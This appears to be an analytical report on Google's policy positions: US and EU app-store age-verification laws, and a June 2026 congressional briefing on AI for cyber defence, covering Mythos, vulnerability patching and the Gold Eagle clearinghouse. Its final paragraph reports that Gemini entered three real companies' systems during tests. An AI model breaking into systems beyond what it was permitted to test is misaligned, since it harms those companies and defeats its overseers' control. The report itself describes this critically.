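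Companies that sell age checks thought the bill was too weak. Iain Corby, who heads their trade association, told Privacy Daily (2025) that an early version did not require "any degree of age assurance" and covered only apps. The association's members would profit from stricter rules, but a system that asks users for a birthday does depend on them answering truthfully. Corby also wanted controls "as close to the harm as possible", which is similar to Google's view that each service should be responsible for its own users.

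### Laws and court rulings since 2025

Utah, Texas and Louisiana have passed app-store laws. Utah's governor signed the first in March 2025, according to Fortune's *Google and Apple will have to verify kids' ages when downloading apps* (2025). Talk Android's *Google Is Rolling Out Age Checks On The Play Store* says Utah's law took effect on 7 May 2026 and Louisiana's on 1 July, but Cobler and Nguyen (2026), in *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*, last updated on 6 July, write that neither law had taken effect.

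The courts have focused on a Texas law that requires app stores to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent before anyone under 18 downloads an app or makes an in-app purchase. In December 2025 Judge Robert Pitman blocked the law as a likely violation of the First Amendment, comparing it to requiring every bookstore to check customers' ages at the door.

In June 2026, the Fifth Circuit let Texas enforce the law while the appeal continued. It reasoned that an app listing proposes a commercial transaction, so Texas probably needs to show only a "reasonable fit" between the law and its aim of protecting children. The Supreme Court declined to intervene on 6 July. When the appeals court heard full argument on 4 August, the judges seemed to be considering sending the case back to Pitman, according to Swift's *US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law* (2026). The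 Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, had joined two other groups in filing a brief against the law. The Internet Society's *Safety Over Bans* (2026) objects to the privacy and security problems such broad checks create.

California's AB 1043 takes effect in 2027. In August 2026, legislators passed AB 1856 to amend it, after removing an expansion that Alajaji (2026) describes in *California Steps Back From Dangerous Expansion of its Age-Gating Law* as a threat to people's privacy "just to browse the internet". In September, the governor signed AB 1709, which EFF's Liu and Alajaji (2026) call a functional ban on social media for under-16s in *Governor Newsom Signs Student-Backed Digital Literacy Bills Alongside Misguided Bans*. Proof that someone is over 18 is poorly suited to enforcing an age limit of 16.

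Europe has stayed closer to the system Charlet favoured. The European Commission's *Commission urges fast rollout of age verification app* (2026) sets a target of making the EU app available to citizens by the end of the year.

### Has Google kept to the 2025 position?

Google's position on the app-store laws is consistent with the post. Talk Android reports that Google expressed "privacy and trust concerns" about the Texas, Utah and Louisiana laws while preparing to comply with them.

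Google's support for California's law is harder to interpret. In September 2025 Ghanem called AB 1043 "one of the most thoughtful approaches we've seen thus far". Meta also praised the bill, saying it would centralise age verification in app stores and operating systems. Four days earlier, amendments had removed the bill's provisions on parental controls, according to the California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025).

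Read strictly, Charlet's objection covered only operating systems that verify ages for websites, while AB 1043 deals with apps and accepts the age a user enters. The law also treats developers who receive an age signal as knowing their users' age range, which leaves them responsible for what they do next, as Google wanted. But it requires sending developers the sort of age bands that worried Charlet most, although it forbids them to share the data for unrelated purposes.

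Google has moved its own product in the same direction. In July, Feng (2026) announced in *Delivering safer, age-appropriate experiences on Google Play* that Google would open the Play Age Signals API, which tells an app its user's age range, to all Play developers worldwide. The default ranges are 0–12, 13–15, 16–17 and 18 or over, according to Google's developer guide. Biometric Update reports that Google's terms let developers use the signals only for age-appropriate content and experiences.

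Feng says Google never shares a child's age range by default, which preserves the consent that Ghanem demanded in 2025. The limit to risky apps is gone, and Radice's question about eligibility no longer applies because developers now decide for themselves whether to use the tool. Parents get one setting for all apps, so a parent who turns on sharing for a social network also makes the child's age range available to any weather app that uses the API.

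## AI for cyber defence: the June 2026 briefing for congressional staff

On 12 June 2026 Charlet told congressional staff that AI could give defenders of computer systems an advantage over attackers, after a "bumpy ride" in the short term. President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity ten days earlier. Shane Tews of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, moderated the briefing. The other panellists were Ari Schwartz, who works on cybersecurity policy at the law firm Venable and runs the industry's Cybersecurity Coalition; Elizabeth Chernow of the internet provider Comcast; and Prem Trivedi of the Open Technology Institute at New America, another think tank.

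Much of the discussion concerned Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds many software flaws. Anthropic had first offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

### Charlet's account of the threat

Charlet described attackers' use of AI as a trend of several years, not a sudden change caused by Mythos. She said attackers first used AI much as office workers did, to save time and improve their grammar, in this case in phishing emails. Google's *Secure, Empower, Advance* (2024) likewise describes the use of AI in break-ins as limited and mostly confined to social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access.

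Charlet said that by 2026 attackers were using AI at every stage of an attack. In May, Google's threat intelligence group had reported the first case it had seen of an attacker using AI to find and exploit a zero-day vulnerability, a software flaw that attackers can use before its maker has a fix. Charlet did not identify the attacker or the software. A recap from the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy says "an AI system" made the discovery, whereas Charlet said an attacker used AI to make it, which leaves open how much the person did. She also mentioned malware that can act on a victim's device without a human command.

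Both of the Academy's transcripts give the length of the bumpy ride as "12 to 8 months". Charlet almost certainly said 12 to 18 months, because she used that range twice when answering a question later and the recap gives it too. If so, the bumpy ride would end between June and December 2027.

### The defender's dilemma

Charlet's optimism follows the argument of the 2024 paper, whose subtitle is "How AI Can Reverse the Defender's Dilemma". The dilemma is that an attacker needs to succeed once while a defender must succeed every time. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how demanding that is. Suppose that a company has 100 weak points and a 99 per cent chance of closing each one in time, independently of the others. Its chance of closing all of them is:

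0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

Raising the defender's reliability to 99.9 per cent increases that chance to about 0.90. But if the number of weak points that attackers know about then grows to 1,000, the chance falls back to 0.37. AI can increase both the defender's reliability and the number of weak points attackers know about.

Google gives several reasons to expect defenders to gain more than attackers. Every attacker already has some skill, while tens of thousands of small organisations know little or nothing about cybersecurity, so cheap expertise should help those organisations most. Attackers can keep a zero-day secret for years, but they will have fewer to exploit if defenders' AI searches code more thoroughly than people can. Finally, security companies see attacks on many customers and can use that data to train better models. Google calls this last advantage "tenuous", because some attackers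 will have better models than a given defender and others may steal such models.

The point about secrecy is most persuasive for widely used software, where one repair can protect everyone who installs it. The point about small organisations is weaker because attackers can choose the least protected target, so better average security does little for a clinic that has not installed the new tools. Google itself warns that AI could produce "yet another arms race" and prolong the dilemma.

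In the paper, Google therefore asks governments to let operators of critical infrastructure use AI for security, to speed up public procurement and not to let users opt out of AI security functions. It also opposes bans on training with public data, arguing that only lawbreakers would then use that data. Google repeated that argument four months later in the privacy working paper that Charlet introduced.

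### From finding flaws to writing safer code

At the briefing, Charlet explained the mechanism using Google products. Big Sleep looks for flaws in software, and CodeMender writes repairs for them. Charlet acknowledged that creating and applying patches remain a problem, but said AI could help automate both steps.

Wiz, a security product that Google sells, searches a company's systems for attack paths, the routes an intruder could follow from one weakness to the next. For example, a public web server might have a flaw and hold a password to a customer database. Removing the password cuts off that route to the database, even if the server isn't patched for weeks.

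Over the longer term, Charlet wants developers to use AI as they write code, so that fewer flaws arise. She called this "easier said than done". Schwartz added that AI could help companies rewrite old software in safer programming languages, a job that used to be too large to attempt.

Charlet gave no figures for how well these tools work. The 2024 paper reports that Gemini fixed 15 per cent of the bugs found by Google's sanitizers, which check running programs for errors. This produced hundreds of patches but left the remaining bugs for people to deal with. Gemini also wrote new fuzz tests, which feed a program unexpected input to make it fail. These increased the share of code tested by up to 30 per cent across more than 120 open-source projects. Both results come from Google and are old for this field. They are evidence that AI can find and fix flaws, but Charlet's larger claim also requires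 evidence that attackers succeed less often.

### Forty flaws a day

Schwartz described how much work the new models create. A software company in the Glasswing programme told him that two years earlier it had faced 50 known exploits (working methods of attack) for new flaws in all its products. Mythos was now finding 40 a day. If the 50 was a yearly count and the new rate lasted for a year, the increase would be:

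40 × 365 = 14,600

14,600 ÷ 50 = 292

This fits Schwartz's figure of "300 times". In the Academy's recap, the 50 is a total for two years, which would double the ratio. But Schwartz said "two years ago", and his multiple is right only if 50 is the count for one year.

The figure comes second-hand from one unnamed company, and it measures repair work, not attacks. The flaws were already in the software, and in this case the company that could fix them learned of them first. A first scan of old code will probably also find more flaws than later scans. Even so, the company has less time to respond than before. Schwartz said that Mythos both finds a flaw and supplies the code to exploit it, which might once have taken attackers weeks or months to write.

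The cost of repairs challenges Charlet's case more directly. Schwartz had heard from companies that using AI to write repairs is more expensive in computing than using it to find flaws, and takes more human attention. Defenders have to do both, while attackers only have to find a flaw and use it. Companies were already taking programmers off new features to rewrite old code, and one of Schwartz's members called the season "patch summer". He said many executives had not understood that better security would require more AI and more people at the same time.

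The volume also makes it harder to decide what to fix first. Many organisations rely on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates how serious each flaw is. According to Schwartz, about 15 per cent of Mythos's findings are chains of flaws that used to score low but become critical in combination. A company that fixes the highest-scoring flaws first could leave all the flaws in such a chain unfixed.

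### Patching as a coordination problem

Trivedi shared Charlet's optimism about the technology but was more worried about the institutions that have to use it. Much of the power grid and other infrastructure runs new tools on top of old systems, and AI can now quickly find decades of neglected flaws in them. Trivedi said that Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 critical flaws within weeks. He thought organisations would probably have plenty of information about flaws but find it much harder to coordinate the repairs.

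Schwartz described a critical infrastructure company that could test only three patches at a time. One supplier told it to expect 50, and as many every week from each of its other suppliers. Chernow explained that such a company cannot simply install them all, because its engineers have to check that each patch works and does not bring down something else. Tews noted that a new federal directive required repairs within three days, which leaves little time for such checks.

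AI that writes patches faster does not remove this bottleneck. Cloud services offer a partial answer, as the 2024 paper argues, because the provider can test and install an update for all its customers. But the cloud helps less with old equipment in hospitals or power stations. Open-source maintainers are also often short of money and time, and Schwartz wanted Congress to help supply them with funds, programmers and AI tools.

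### Who gets the strongest models first

Chernow wanted infrastructure operators to have advanced models before attackers do. Comcast says it carries half of US broadband traffic, so it would be an obvious candidate for early access. But she objected to how Anthropic had chosen the Glasswing participants. The 16 critical infrastructure sectors depend on each other in complicated ways, and Chernow argued that no single AI company understands them well enough to choose. In a paper for Aspen Digital, she and her colleagues proposed a public and accountable process involving the sectors' own coordinating councils.

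The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the National Security Agency decide which models are powerful enough in cyber operations to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government. This means one company no longer makes the decision alone, but the order gives the sector councils no role and does not require the process to be public. The order also states that its section on these models does not authorise a mandatory licence.

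Tews asked Charlet to comment directly after Chernow set out this proposal. Charlet welcomed the order for trying to put AI in the hands of defenders, then discussed Google Cloud's products, including CodeMender, Big Sleep and Wiz. She did not say who should decide on early access.

Charlet later told Congress that defenders do not need the "absolute like frontier" to make progress, and recommended government procurement, digital modernisation and cloud software. Google sells cloud software and had asked for faster procurement in 2024, but her advice also has support from people who do not sell such software. Trivedi agreed that many of the necessary fixes are fairly basic, and Schwartz said companies still named identity, meaning stolen or misused logins, as their main weakness. Older tools and two-factor authentication can deal with much of the login problem. They are less likely to find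 the chained flaws that a frontier model can discover, so Chernow's argument still holds for the most important networks.

### The clearinghouse and the AI ISAC

The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with other agencies and companies that volunteer. The clearinghouse would coordinate scans so that organisations do not duplicate work, check that reported flaws are real, and help decide which patches to release first.

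An earlier plan called for an AI information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a body through which firms in one sector exchange warnings about threats. Schwartz recalled that the idea came from Trump's first executive order on AI, but Cybersecurity Dive traces it to the administration's AI Action Plan, which gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and two other offices.

Charlet saw no conflict between the two bodies. She thought a clearinghouse could handle flaws that existing disclosure processes were unsuited to, while an AI ISAC could discuss broader threats such as adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. She added that banks and hospitals would still need their own ISACs because they face AI attacks too. Schwartz was less sure, saying both plans were so vague that one could imagine them clashing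 or turning out to be the same thing. He also reported unease about an ISAC run by DHS, since companies had created almost all the successful ones.

The government launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, in July 2026. It was already operating at launch, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The White House (2026) promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before" but did not say how many flaws the clearinghouse had handled. The law firm K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted on 29 July that companies still had no guidance on how to take part, what confidentiality they would have or how the government would set priorities.

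By September, Gold Eagle's role was clearer. Another law firm, Wiley Rein, explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that Gold Eagle checks AI-generated reports and removes duplicates. It then passes the results to software makers through VINCE, the disclosure platform that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) already used. Traditional reports are still meant to go directly to VINCE. This is close to the division of labour that Charlet described for vulnerability handling.

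In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that outside experts thought the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown, but that the system could help organisations decide what to patch first. Schwartz's infrastructure company needed that kind of help. GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* adds that success depends on whether companies trust the system enough to share what they find.

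The AI ISAC has made less visible progress. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a CISA official, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and had no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Charlet was therefore predicting how the two bodies would fit together before one of them existed. CISA also has no visible part in a newer White House project on AI security, Geller reported in October in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026).

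### Legal protection for sharing

Companies may hesitate to report their own weaknesses if doing so exposes them to lawsuits or regulators. Schwartz's main request to Congress was a long extension of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about threats. Chernow and Trivedi immediately agreed. In September the House approved an extension only until 11 December 2026 (Alger, 2026, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*).

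Schwartz had also hoped for the return of a federal advisory council where companies and agencies could discuss threats to infrastructure. DHS has revived it as ANCHOR-CI, but without the liability protections that made executives willing to speak openly, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Both developments make Trivedi's coordination problem harder, even if the defensive tools improve.

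An audience member asked whether the order was enough or Congress needed to legislate. Charlet welcomed the order as part of the work ahead and said the technology gave reason for optimism in the medium to long term, but she did not say whether a new law was necessary. Schwartz called the short term "unfathomably bad". He thought ordinary unpatched flaws might largely disappear in the long term, although insider threats and other problems would remain. Charlet also reminded the audience of basics such as password management and urged preparation for quantum computers that could break current encryption. Google plans to complete its move to quantum-resistant cryptography by 2029.

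### Attack and defence since the briefing

At the Black Hat security conference in August, Nick Andersen, by then CISA's acting director, called for "ruthless prioritization" because AI systems were finding flaws at unprecedented speed and volume, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. CISA also advised organisations to automate the ranking of flaws wherever possible.

That fits Charlet's forecast of a difficult adjustment, but it concerns the defenders' workload, not how often attackers succeed. The more important part of the forecast, that defenders will come out ahead, cannot be settled before 2027. A useful test would be whether organisations fix serious flaws faster than attackers exploit them, and whether small organisations improve along with large ones.

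By September 2026 Google had confirmed that Gemini entered real companies' systems during tests, a problem the panel did not discuss. The Indian Express puts the number at three in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). In 2024 Google wrote that people must be able to audit autonomous defence systems and redirect or stop them, but asked that rules on human involvement depend on the risk. A model that can break into a network is useful to a security team only if it stays within the systems the team has permission to test.
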